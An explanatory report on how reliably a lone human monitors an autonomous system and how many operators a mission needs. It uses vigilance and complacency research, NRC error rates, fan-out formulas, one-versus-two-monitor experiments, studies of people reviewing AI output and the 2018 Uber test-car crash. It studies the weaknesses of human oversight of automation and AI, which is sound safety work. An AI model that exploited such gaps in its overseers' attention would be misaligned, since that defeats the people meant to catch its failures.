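# One human overseeing an autonomous system: how reliable a lone operator is, and how many people such missions need

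## What a lone operator has to do, and how to measure reliability

Supervisory control is the job of watching a system that acts by itself and stepping in when it goes wrong. Ship's officers do it when a ship is on autopilot, as do reactor operators and the people who oversee spacecraft, self-driving cars and software agents. In most of these settings several people share the watch, but in some a lone operator is the only person on duty who can notice and correct the system's failure, with no second person checking. That person may be tired, under stress and out of reach of help.

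The number of people a mission must carry depends on how often a lone operator will catch a failure, but very little research has studied people who are truly alone. Most data on isolation come from small groups living together, and most data on inattentive monitoring come from short laboratory sessions, so any figure about lone operators is partly an extrapolation.

In the essay *Automation*, Sheridan, one of the engineers who shaped the idea of supervisory control, lists six functions of the human supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Planning and programming mostly happen before the watch begins. Once a failure is under way, the outcome depends on monitoring, diagnosis and intervention.

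### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting in time

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, splits the job in a similar way in order to put numbers on it. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, is a method for estimating the chance that people fail at a safety task. It divides the task into detection (noticing cues or gathering information), understanding (fitting the information into a picture of the situation), decisionmaking and action. A fifth function covers coordination between teams. A failure at any step sinks the whole task, so the chance of failing is one minus the chance of getting through every step:

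P(step error) = 1 − (1 − p_detect)(1 − p_understand)(1 − p_decide)(1 − p_act)

The method then accounts for time with P(too late), the chance that the person needs more time than is available. The overall error probability is 1 − (1 − P(step error))(1 − P(too late)).

When no alarm directly announces a failure, the operator has to go looking for it, and NRC puts the chance of missing it at 0.05. If the key pieces of evidence are tangled together, the chance of misreading them is 0.1. The error rate is 0.01 for a decision with ambiguous criteria and 0.001 for carrying out a straightforward procedure with many steps. Under these conditions, the operator notices, diagnoses, decides and acts correctly with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.85, and fails about 15 times in 100. A one-in-ten chance of running out of time raises that to about 24 in 100. Apart from running out of time,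 nearly all of the error comes from noticing and diagnosing. These are planning figures generalised from many kinds of task, and they apply to both individuals and teams.

Diagnosis is hardest in a highly integrated system, one whose parts are so coupled that one fault causes many symptoms in different places. Suppose a spacecraft's power supply sags, and as a result a pump slows, the cabin warms, a navigation sensor drops out and the radio resets. The operator sees four problems in four subsystems, and no display shows that the power supply is the cause. To find it, the operator has to hold all four problems in mind and work out what they share. For this kind of load, the NRC puts the error rate at 0.02 when a person has to work with two relations at once, 0.045 with three, 0.1 with four and 0.3 with more than four. It gives a rate of 0.1 for conflicting symptoms and 0.3 for misleading key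 information. A lone operator, unlike a crew, can't divide up the symptoms and has to take them in turn while the time available shrinks.

Taking over is slow even when the fault is obvious. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review of how engineers design for human supervision, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) cite a finding from automated driving that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 750 metres in that time. They also point out that an overseer needs both enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to change it.

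### Why people miss rare failures

People are poor at noticing rare events. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, these observers were trained and motivated but missed more blips the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, for which the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test. A pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and subjects had to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

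Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found it in a wide range of tasks. According to the same chapter, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three early laboratories. Detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent in one of them, and from roughly 70 percent to a little over 50 percent in the other two.

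Those subjects saw about 30 signals an hour, whereas a lone operator may wait months for one. The rarer signals are, the less well people detect them, so the laboratory figures may overstate a lone operator's reliability. On the other hand, many real failures set off an alarm, unlike the flashes and pointers in these experiments.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging the subject to be especially attentive had no effect. Someone working alone can't easily get most of these remedies, because a break requires somebody to take over and feedback requires failures to comment on. The telephone call is the exception, because a person far away can make it.

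Researchers still dispute why detection declines during a watch. Watchers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from background, or they may raise their criterion, which is how sure they want to be before reporting anything. In many experiments false alarms fall along with correct detections, which suggests that watchers become more reluctant to report. *The vigilance decrement* raises a third possibility, that for part of the watch people have looked away, dozed or started thinking about something else. An operator who saw something odd and let it pass needs permission to act on weak evidence, while one whose mind was elsewhere needs a loud noise to bring their attention back.

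Automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has usually been right, can look like the vigilance decrement to an observer. Rest reverses the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch, but an operator can start a shift rested and already complacent because complacency grows with the machine's good record. Complacency is also partly reasonable, since most checks of a reliable machine find nothing. Experimenters have reproduced it in simulated cockpits and similar tasks.

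*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper drawing mainly on factories and process plants, is the classic account of how automation changes the human role. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over in abnormal conditions, and does both less well as the automation improves.

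Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but an unpractised one overshoots and makes it oscillate, then cannot tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the swings. To diagnose a fault, an operator needs knowledge that people recall well only if they use it often, and a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller does not have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

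An operator monitoring an automatic controller can miss a developing fault because the controller compensates for it, keeping the readings normal until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

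Bainbridge offered an argument rather than an experiment, and one of her premises is too strong. She wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention to a nearly uneventful source for more than about half an hour, but Mackworth's subjects, though they got worse over half an hour, still detected most of the signals. The rest of her argument has held up better. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her paper three decades later through case studies in three domains and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Bainbridge's operator could sometimes call a more experienced colleague, though even that colleague would be out of practice. This detail matters especially for a lone operator.

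### The arithmetic of one monitor and two

Let the automation fail λ times per thousand hours, and let m be the operator's miss probability: the chance that a failure goes uncorrected, whether because the operator did not notice it, misread it, chose badly or acted too late. Then

uncorrected failures = λ × m.

With ten failures per thousand hours and m = 0.3, three go uncorrected. But λ and m are not independent. Suppose engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, so that λ falls from 10 to 1, but the operator becomes bored and out of practice, and m rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Uncorrected failures fall from 1.0 to 0.5 per thousand hours, a factor of two where the engineers expected ten. A safety case that multiplies the new λ by the old m will underestimate uncorrected failures by a factor of five.

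A measurement of reliability must include the rate of unnecessary interventions as well as m. An operator could miss nothing by intervening all the time, but that would defeat the purpose of the automation and add new errors.

Now add a second monitor with the same m. If the two miss failures independently, both miss with probability m². They rarely are independent. They look at the same displays, rely on the same alarms, had the same training and may be equally far into the night. Write ρ for the correlation between their misses. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability m, the covariance is ρm(1 − m), and the chance that both occur is the independent value plus the covariance:

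P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each person misses a failure with probability m = 0.3, the probability that both miss it is 0.09 when their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195 at a correlation of ρ = 0.5, and 0.30 at ρ = 1, the same as for one person. A second monitor therefore catches 70 percent of the failures the first one misses when ρ = 0, 35 percent when ρ = 0.5, and none when ρ = 1.

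Two people's misses can be correlated even when neither influences the other, because some failures are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all failures are easy to see, with a miss probability of 0.05, and half are hard, with a miss probability of 0.55. Each monitor still misses 30 percent overall. But both miss an easy failure with probability 0.0025 and a hard one with probability 0.3025, which averages to about 0.15 and corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. Such a spread in difficulty is likely in a highly integrated system, where some faults look like others.

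The formula assumes that m stays the same when a colleague joins. But people may check less when they know somebody else is checking, and experiments comparing crews of one and two have tested whether they do.

### How many machines one person can watch

An operator whose machine needs little attention has time to spare, and employers tend to fill spare time with more machines. The usual estimate of how far this can go is fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise before some wait too long for attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its last instruction. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. Then

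fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If each drone can fly unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can oversee 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 drones. While the operator attends to one, the other five fly unattended.

At six drones, however, the operator is busy every minute of the shift, and each request must arrive just as the operator finishes the last one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report earlier studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is four drones. Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time to the denominator. This includes queueing, since people solve complex problems one at a time, and the delay before the operator realises that a drone needs help. If the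 drone in the example waits three minutes on average, fan-out becomes 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the first estimate.

In a simulated military mission, operators each supervised four drones. Accounting for waiting times reduced the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by up to 67 percent. The largest source of delay was operators not noticing that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that called on the operator only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 percent.

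Trust also distorts the estimate, because an operator who doubts a robot will step in before it needs help. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish the time a robot can manage alone from the time the human thinks it can. As the gap between them grows, actual fan-out falls further below what the robot would allow. In their study, the two most common models overestimated actual fan-out. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, in contrast, uses mathematics and simulation to argue that the largest manageable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out figure, depending on the order in which the operator serves the robots and how much their timings vary. The lower estimates are the safer guide for staffing a safety-critical post because they allow for an operator who fails to notice that a robot needs help.

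The formula's larger omission is rare failures. Fan-out measures the demand for routine attention, but it has no term for the chance of missing an unannounced fault or for the harm a miss would do. A machine that runs for 30 days and then needs an hour of attention has a fan-out of 721, but that does not mean one person can safely oversee 721 of them. Regulators have therefore set their own limits. *Annotated Bibliography (1997–2021)*, a survey for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Hu, Nelson and colleagues (2022), cites a 2019 permission in which the FAA limits the delivery company Wing Aviation to five drones per pilot at a time.

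### Posts and people

"One operator" can mean one employee or one post, which is a duty position that somebody must fill. The number of people needed to keep a post filled is a separate quantity. For drone operations, Hu and colleagues call the roles "crew requirements" and the headcount "staffing requirements", and they note that the literature seldom distinguishes the two.

Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave, illness and training take up 15 percent of working time, it takes 4.9 people. At sea or in space, where the crew stays on board all week, three people on eight-hour watches can cover the same post, but each works 56 hours a week with no day off. If one falls ill, the other two must each work twelve hours a day.

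Adding a second monitor to a post staffed around the clock therefore requires another 4.2 people on land, or three on a ship. With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the second monitor reduces missed failures from 30 percent to 19.5 percent. Spending the same money on a better alarm, or on a second person only during the risky hours, might reduce them more.

A lone operator has to sleep, so a mission with a crew of one cannot keep a post filled around the clock. For perhaps a third of every day, the machine runs unwatched. During those hours, safety depends on an alarm that wakes the operator or on a safe state, a condition the system can reach and hold without human action, such as a stopped car or a shut-down reactor. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Systems like an aircraft in flight are more difficult because they cannot just stop, so someone or something has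 to stabilise them.

### Alone, isolated, tired or frightened

Accounts of lone operators often run four conditions together. They can occur separately, and the evidence for each comes from different places.

| Condition | Meaning | Someone with only this condition | NRC multiplier for detection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on duty | No second person checks | A rested night controller who goes home to a family | 1.1 (placeholder) or 10 |
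| Socially isolated | Contact with few or no other people for weeks or months | A rested member of a remote base who works in pairs | None listed |
| Short of sleep | Too little sleep, or badly timed sleep | A new parent on a day shift among colleagues | 2 |
| Under acute stress | Danger or urgency at this moment | A full, rested crew fighting a fire | 2 for time pressure, 1.2 (placeholder) for emotional stress |

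The multipliers come from the same NRC method as the error rates above. Sleep deprivation doubles errors in detection and action but raises errors in understanding by only 21 percent and errors in decision by 11 percent. By these figures, a tired operator who notices a fault can still reason about it fairly well.

An analyst using the method can account for working alone in two ways, with very different results. An analyst who records a lack of backup or cross-checking under "staffing" multiplies the chance of error by 1.1, a placeholder that NRC uses where research indicates harm but provides no usable numbers. An analyst who records missing or ineffective peer-checking under "work processes" multiplies the chance of error in detection and action by 10. In the earlier example, the first choice raises the chance of missing the fault from 0.05 to 0.055, and the second raises it to 0.5.

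The method's twenty factors do not include social isolation. That is reasonable for a power station, whose staff go home after the shift, but it means planners of polar or space missions have no figure for its effect. Field studies cannot easily supply one, because a solitary caretaker at a winter station may be alone on duty, isolated, sleeping badly and at times afraid, and any of the four could cause a drop in performance.

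## Laboratory tests of one monitor against two

Mackworth's subjects watched a dial without automated help. A lone operator usually has an automatic system that catches most faults, and from the early 1990s psychologists tested how such systems change the way people monitor. In most of their experiments, one person monitored a desktop simulation for an hour or two. In a few, two people shared the same task, and those are directly relevant to staffing.

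### Complacency under a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 subjects fly a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The subjects tracked a target by hand, managed fuel, and tried to catch system malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. For some subjects, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

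After about 20 minutes, subjects with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than subjects with the variable one. Some constant routines were steadily poor and others steadily good, so steadiness itself seems to have made people less vigilant. This was the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures.

The effect disappeared when subjects had nothing to do but monitor. They then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency in this task therefore depended on how people divided their attention between monitoring and other work. Filling a lone operator's spare time with more machines could bring the problem back, though an idle operator is still subject to the vigilance decrement.

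*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It concluded much the same about automation bias, which means using a machine's output in place of one's own checking. People with this bias miss problems because the automation did not report them (omission errors) and follow wrong machine instructions even though other information contradicts them (commission errors).

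### What an automated aid gives and takes away

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both errors in a study for NASA. Her final report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short flights on a desktop simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

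Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Of the six unprompted events, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 (3 percent), and students with it missed 2.44 (41 percent). Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even a wrong one, so a missed event was one the student did not react to at all.

The aid still raised overall accuracy, from 83.68 correct responses in 100 to 88.67. In Skitka's data, aided students gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but about 2.3 fewer on the events where it stayed silent and 3.9 fewer on those where it gave false instructions, for a net gain of five. This total counts all errors as equally serious. If an error made when the aid fails does more than about 1.8 times the damage of an ordinary one (11.2 ÷ 6.2), the aid does more harm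 than good. That could easily happen in a highly integrated system, because the faults that automation fails to announce may be the ones its designers did not foresee.

Aided students erred even more often when the aid gave a false instruction than when it stayed silent. On average they followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

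These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent. Their general doubt evidently did not make them check the aid when it was wrong. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, Skitka asked about this feeling after the flights, so some students may have been explaining their errors to themselves.

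### Adding a second person

Everyone in that experiment worked alone. To test whether a second person helps, Skitka recruited another 144 students and had 48 work alone and the rest work in 48 pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, this time over four flights. In each pair, one student was randomly chosen as the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared the monitoring and also worked through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

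Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Neither average differed significantly between solo operators and pairs.

A one-person crew that misses 1.85 events in six has a miss rate of about 0.31. If two people with that miss rate missed events independently, the pair would miss 0.31² of the events, or about 0.57 out of six, which is far fewer than one person would miss.

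The experiment was big enough to detect a drop of that size. Omission scores had a standard deviation of 1.81, so the difference between the means of 48 solos and 48 pairs has a standard error of roughly 1.81 × √(2/48), or 0.37. A true gap of 1.28 omissions (1.85 − 0.57) is about three and a half standard errors, and the experiment would have detected it more than nine times in ten. But it would have failed to detect a true gap of half an omission, over a quarter of all the misses, about three times in four. The result is therefore good evidence against independence, but only weak evidence that pairs and solos perform equally well. In their 2000 journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error, which is more than a null result can support.

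The set-up also limited how much the second person could help. The co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, see that a gauge had gone red, and get the pilot to press the button before the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. A pair could therefore fail even when one of them had noticed. The arithmetic also created the competing workload under which Parasuraman and colleagues had found complacency. The subjects were students earning course credit, with a few minutes of practice and nothing at stake. A second officer with working controls and a trained habit of cross-checking might help much more.

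NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots, who also showed automation bias. According to Skitka, it tested only two-person crews, so there is no basis for comparing how often crews and single pilots make these errors. Later papers have sometimes cited research on aircrews as if it settled that question.

In a separate study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline pilots scenarios with automation failures and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the fact, and conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. Some pilots also reported remembering cues that had never appeared, which is a reason to distrust an operator's own account of what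 the instruments showed.

### Social loafing

One explanation for the missing benefit is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people detecting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Other research found the opposite effect, social facilitation, in which the presence of others improves performance, at least on familiar tasks. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever response comes most readily, which helps a practised person and can hinder someone struggling with a new task. If he is right, results from novices are a poor guide to how much a veteran crew gains from a second member.

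Skitka counted a crew's errors but did not record who had looked at what, and so could not distinguish loafing from other causes. A group at the Technical University of Berlin built a task that made this distinction possible. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave one version to 36 people, nearly all students (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016). An automatic system ran the reactions in a simulated chemical plant and displayed a diagnosis and a planned action on each of 144 trials. To verify them, subjects had to click two buttons that revealed the raw data, while also doing mental arithmetic and operating valves. Some subjects believed they were solely responsible for the monitoring, while others believed they shared it with a partner on the far side of a partition and that only the team's result would count. The automation never failed during the test.

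On average, solo subjects fully checked 112 of the 144 trials, while subjects with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125 trials, counting those that either partner had checked, which was not significantly more than solo subjects covered. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person.

Their results support adding a second person more than that conclusion suggests. Solo subjects left about 32 trials unchecked and pairs about 19, a reduction of 40 percent. With only about nine pairs, even a real difference of that size could fail to reach significance. The trend over time is more worrying, because the pairs' lead was clear in the first eight minutes or so and then almost disappeared. As the 48 minutes went on, solo subjects checked slightly more and partnered subjects slightly less.

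In the same data, pairs fell short of their potential because each partner checked less than someone working alone. Two people checking independently, each as diligently as someone working alone, would have covered about 137 trials between them, but pairs covered 125. Two independent people checking at the lower rate would have covered about 120, so reduced effort explains the entire shortfall, without any tendency for partners to miss the same trials. That may not hold when machines fail, because a deceptive fault can mislead both partners at once.

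The group also ran experiments in which the automation failed. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found that people who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two further experiments, in which people with a partner found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person.

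A loss of that size cancels the benefit of a second monitor only if the solo operator is very good. Suppose a solo operator finds a share d of failures and each member of a pair finds 0.75d. If they miss independently, the pair finds 1 − (1 − 0.75d)², which exceeds d whenever d is below about 0.89. If a pair does no better than a solo operator below that level, something else must also be lowering its detection rate, and correlated misses are the obvious candidate. The table illustrates this with Skitka's crew experiment. It starts from a solo miss rate of 0.31 and takes a correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example of easy and hard failures.

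| Assumption about the pair | Each person's miss rate | Expected omissions out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, independent misses | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Full effort, correlation of 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Each finds a quarter fewer, independent misses | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| Each finds a quarter fewer, correlation of 0.3 | 0.48 | 1.84 |

The last row almost exactly matches the 1.85 that Skitka observed. The match is partly luck, since nobody measured the correlation in that experiment, but it shows that moderate loafing and moderate correlation together can cancel the benefit of a second person.

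The most important contrary finding comes from the same Berlin experiments. When partnered subjects in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and teams did better than lone monitors. In the 2013 experiment, expecting feedback had already reduced loafing. A second monitor can therefore add detections, provided that each person's checking is visible. This seems to conflict with the result for pilots, on whom imposed accountability had no significant effect, though professionals may have had less room to improve than students.

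Cymek and colleagues describe an argument by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, that adding still more people can eventually make monitoring less reliable, because loafing outweighs the benefit of redundancy. For example, if each operator catches 90 percent of failures alone, and each operator's rate falls by 15 percentage points for every colleague added, two or three operators together catch about 94 percent, four catch 91 percent and five catch 83 percent, assuming they miss failures independently.

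Loafing requires a partner, and a lone operator has no human one. The machine may fill that role, since those of Skitka's students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. The Berlin group has since begun to study loafing with machines directly, in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), where people believed they were working in a team with a robot. Cymek told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the laboratory setting limits such work and that the field needs tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. Loafing is hard to reproduce in an experiment because people know that somebody is watching them. The researchers expect a greater loss of motivation on long, routine shifts with little feedback. If they are right, laboratory results understate the problem for a pair on a quiet night watch.

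### Training and the experience of failure

Skitka's crew experiment also tested remedies other than adding a second person. A third of the crews were told they could verify the aid's instructions, a third were told they must, and a third heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

Only the explanation reduced commission errors. Crews that received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training. Crews that had to verify followed 3.31, not significantly fewer than the ordinary group, and the on-screen prompt had no effect. No training reduced omission errors, which makes sense because a trained person has no cue to check when the system is silent, as they do when it gives a wrong instruction.

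Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since even the best-trained crews followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act obliges companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable those systems' overseers to be aware of automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that this is a weak safeguard, since awareness did not change how often crews made omission errors.

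People learn more from experiencing an automated aid's failure than from hearing about one. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule, with an aid that sometimes misdiagnosed faults. They found that the aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes. They also describe earlier studies with the same kind of task, in which between 21 and 75 percent of subjects followed a wrong diagnosis. Subjects who had never seen the aid fail in training were the least inclined to verify its diagnoses. Most of those who checked all the relevant data avoided the error, but a minority looked at the contradicting figures and followed the aid anyway. The researchers attribute such cases either to people discounting what they saw or to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which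 people look at the right number but do not take it in.

An operator trained this way can still drift back into complacency after months of smooth running. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes one remedy, a system that would periodically force security analysts to review cases the automation could have handled alone. The stated aim is to keep reliability variable, since people caught more failures in 1993 when it varied than when it was constant. The proposal still needs a trial, but it is attractive for remote posts because software can schedule the reviews without a second person on site.

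### People reviewing the output of AI

Many experiments since 2025 have used a fallible AI model that offers an answer, which a human then accepts or rejects. Because the reviewers are given a specific answer to judge, these studies provide more evidence about commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, than about whether people notice a fault that nobody announced.

Results for people working alone resemble those of Skitka's aid experiment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court filings in cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant has not responded. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the accuracy they gained from good advice outweighed what they lost to bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of assistance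 raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but made no significant difference when the AI was wrong. That is worrying for oversight, because the human is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

Expertise helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on judgments about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66 percent of the time and members of the public 75.5 percent of the time.

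There is less evidence on groups. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI models. When a team's first answer was correct, wrong AI advice misled it 1.7 percent of the time. When AI models agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10 percent. Teams evidently took agreement as confirmation, although models that share a blind spot can agree on a wrong answer. These figures do not show how the same people would have done alone. Natali et al. (2026) studied groups that deliberate before or after seeing an AI's advice, and describe their measurement of how far AI misleads groups as the first of its kind.

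Another approach is to pair the human with the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the person's and the AI's judgments separately and then combining them, instead of showing the person the AI's advice first. For a lone operator, this preserves some of the independence that would otherwise require a human partner, but it works only for decisions that can wait for both judgments.

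European law requires two people in one narrow case. The AI Act, as reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), bars an organisation using certain biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Separate checks help prevent one reviewer from copying the other, but they do not stop loafing. The Berlin subjects sat behind partitions and could not talk, yet they still checked less because they believed somebody else was checking too.

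## The 2018 Uber test car crash, after the second operator was removed

In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of operators from two to one in the self-driving cars it was testing on public roads. About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and looking down. Cameras and sensors recorded the whole trip, so investigators could follow her attention second by second, which is rare outside a laboratory.

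According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Vasquez, who was alone on duty, had completed it 73 times with the automated system driving. She had been at the wheel for about 45 minutes that evening, and the investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

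### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not calculate that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

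By then only hard braking could help, and two of Uber's decisions had ruled that out. The first was to switch off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

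The second decision was to have Uber's own software wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. If moderately hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car only gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

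Uber relied on the operator to see such an emergency and take over, but nothing alerted Vasquez when the one-second delay began. Footage from the inward-facing camera shows that for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it struck Herzberg. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its logs show no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

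The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and prevent the crash. In a test at the site, a police officer at the wheel could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, so the test shows that the line of sight was clear but is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg. Human-factors expert Marc Green is more doubtful, concluding in *Death By Uber 4* that some normal drivers would have hit her too.

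### What the second operator had done

Vasquez began her training in 2017 as the second operator, whom Uber called an event tagger. The tagger sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual on the road or in the system's behaviour. The person in the driver's seat watched the road and stayed ready to take over.

Uber merged the two operators' jobs into one in September and October 2017. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that reduced tagging to one or two touches while the car was moving, and it told the NTSB that using one operator allowed it to run more test cars. With one operator per car instead of two, the same staff can cover twice as many hours of driving. At the time of the crash, the Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars.

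The remaining operator had to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and also tag events. After a takeover, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds so that the operator could record how critical the event had been. Operators were therefore supposed to look at a screen, if possible, just after taking control of the car. Parasuraman and colleagues had found complacency under this kind of competing work. However, Vasquez had not needed to use the tablet for 19 minutes before the crash. The extra workload was a real drawback of removing the second operator, but it does not explain why she was looking at her phone.

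Removing the second operator also weakened Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber recorded them on camera, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible infraction. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but an operator driving alone had no colleague in the car to do so, so the change removed the most likely reason for anyone to check the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017.

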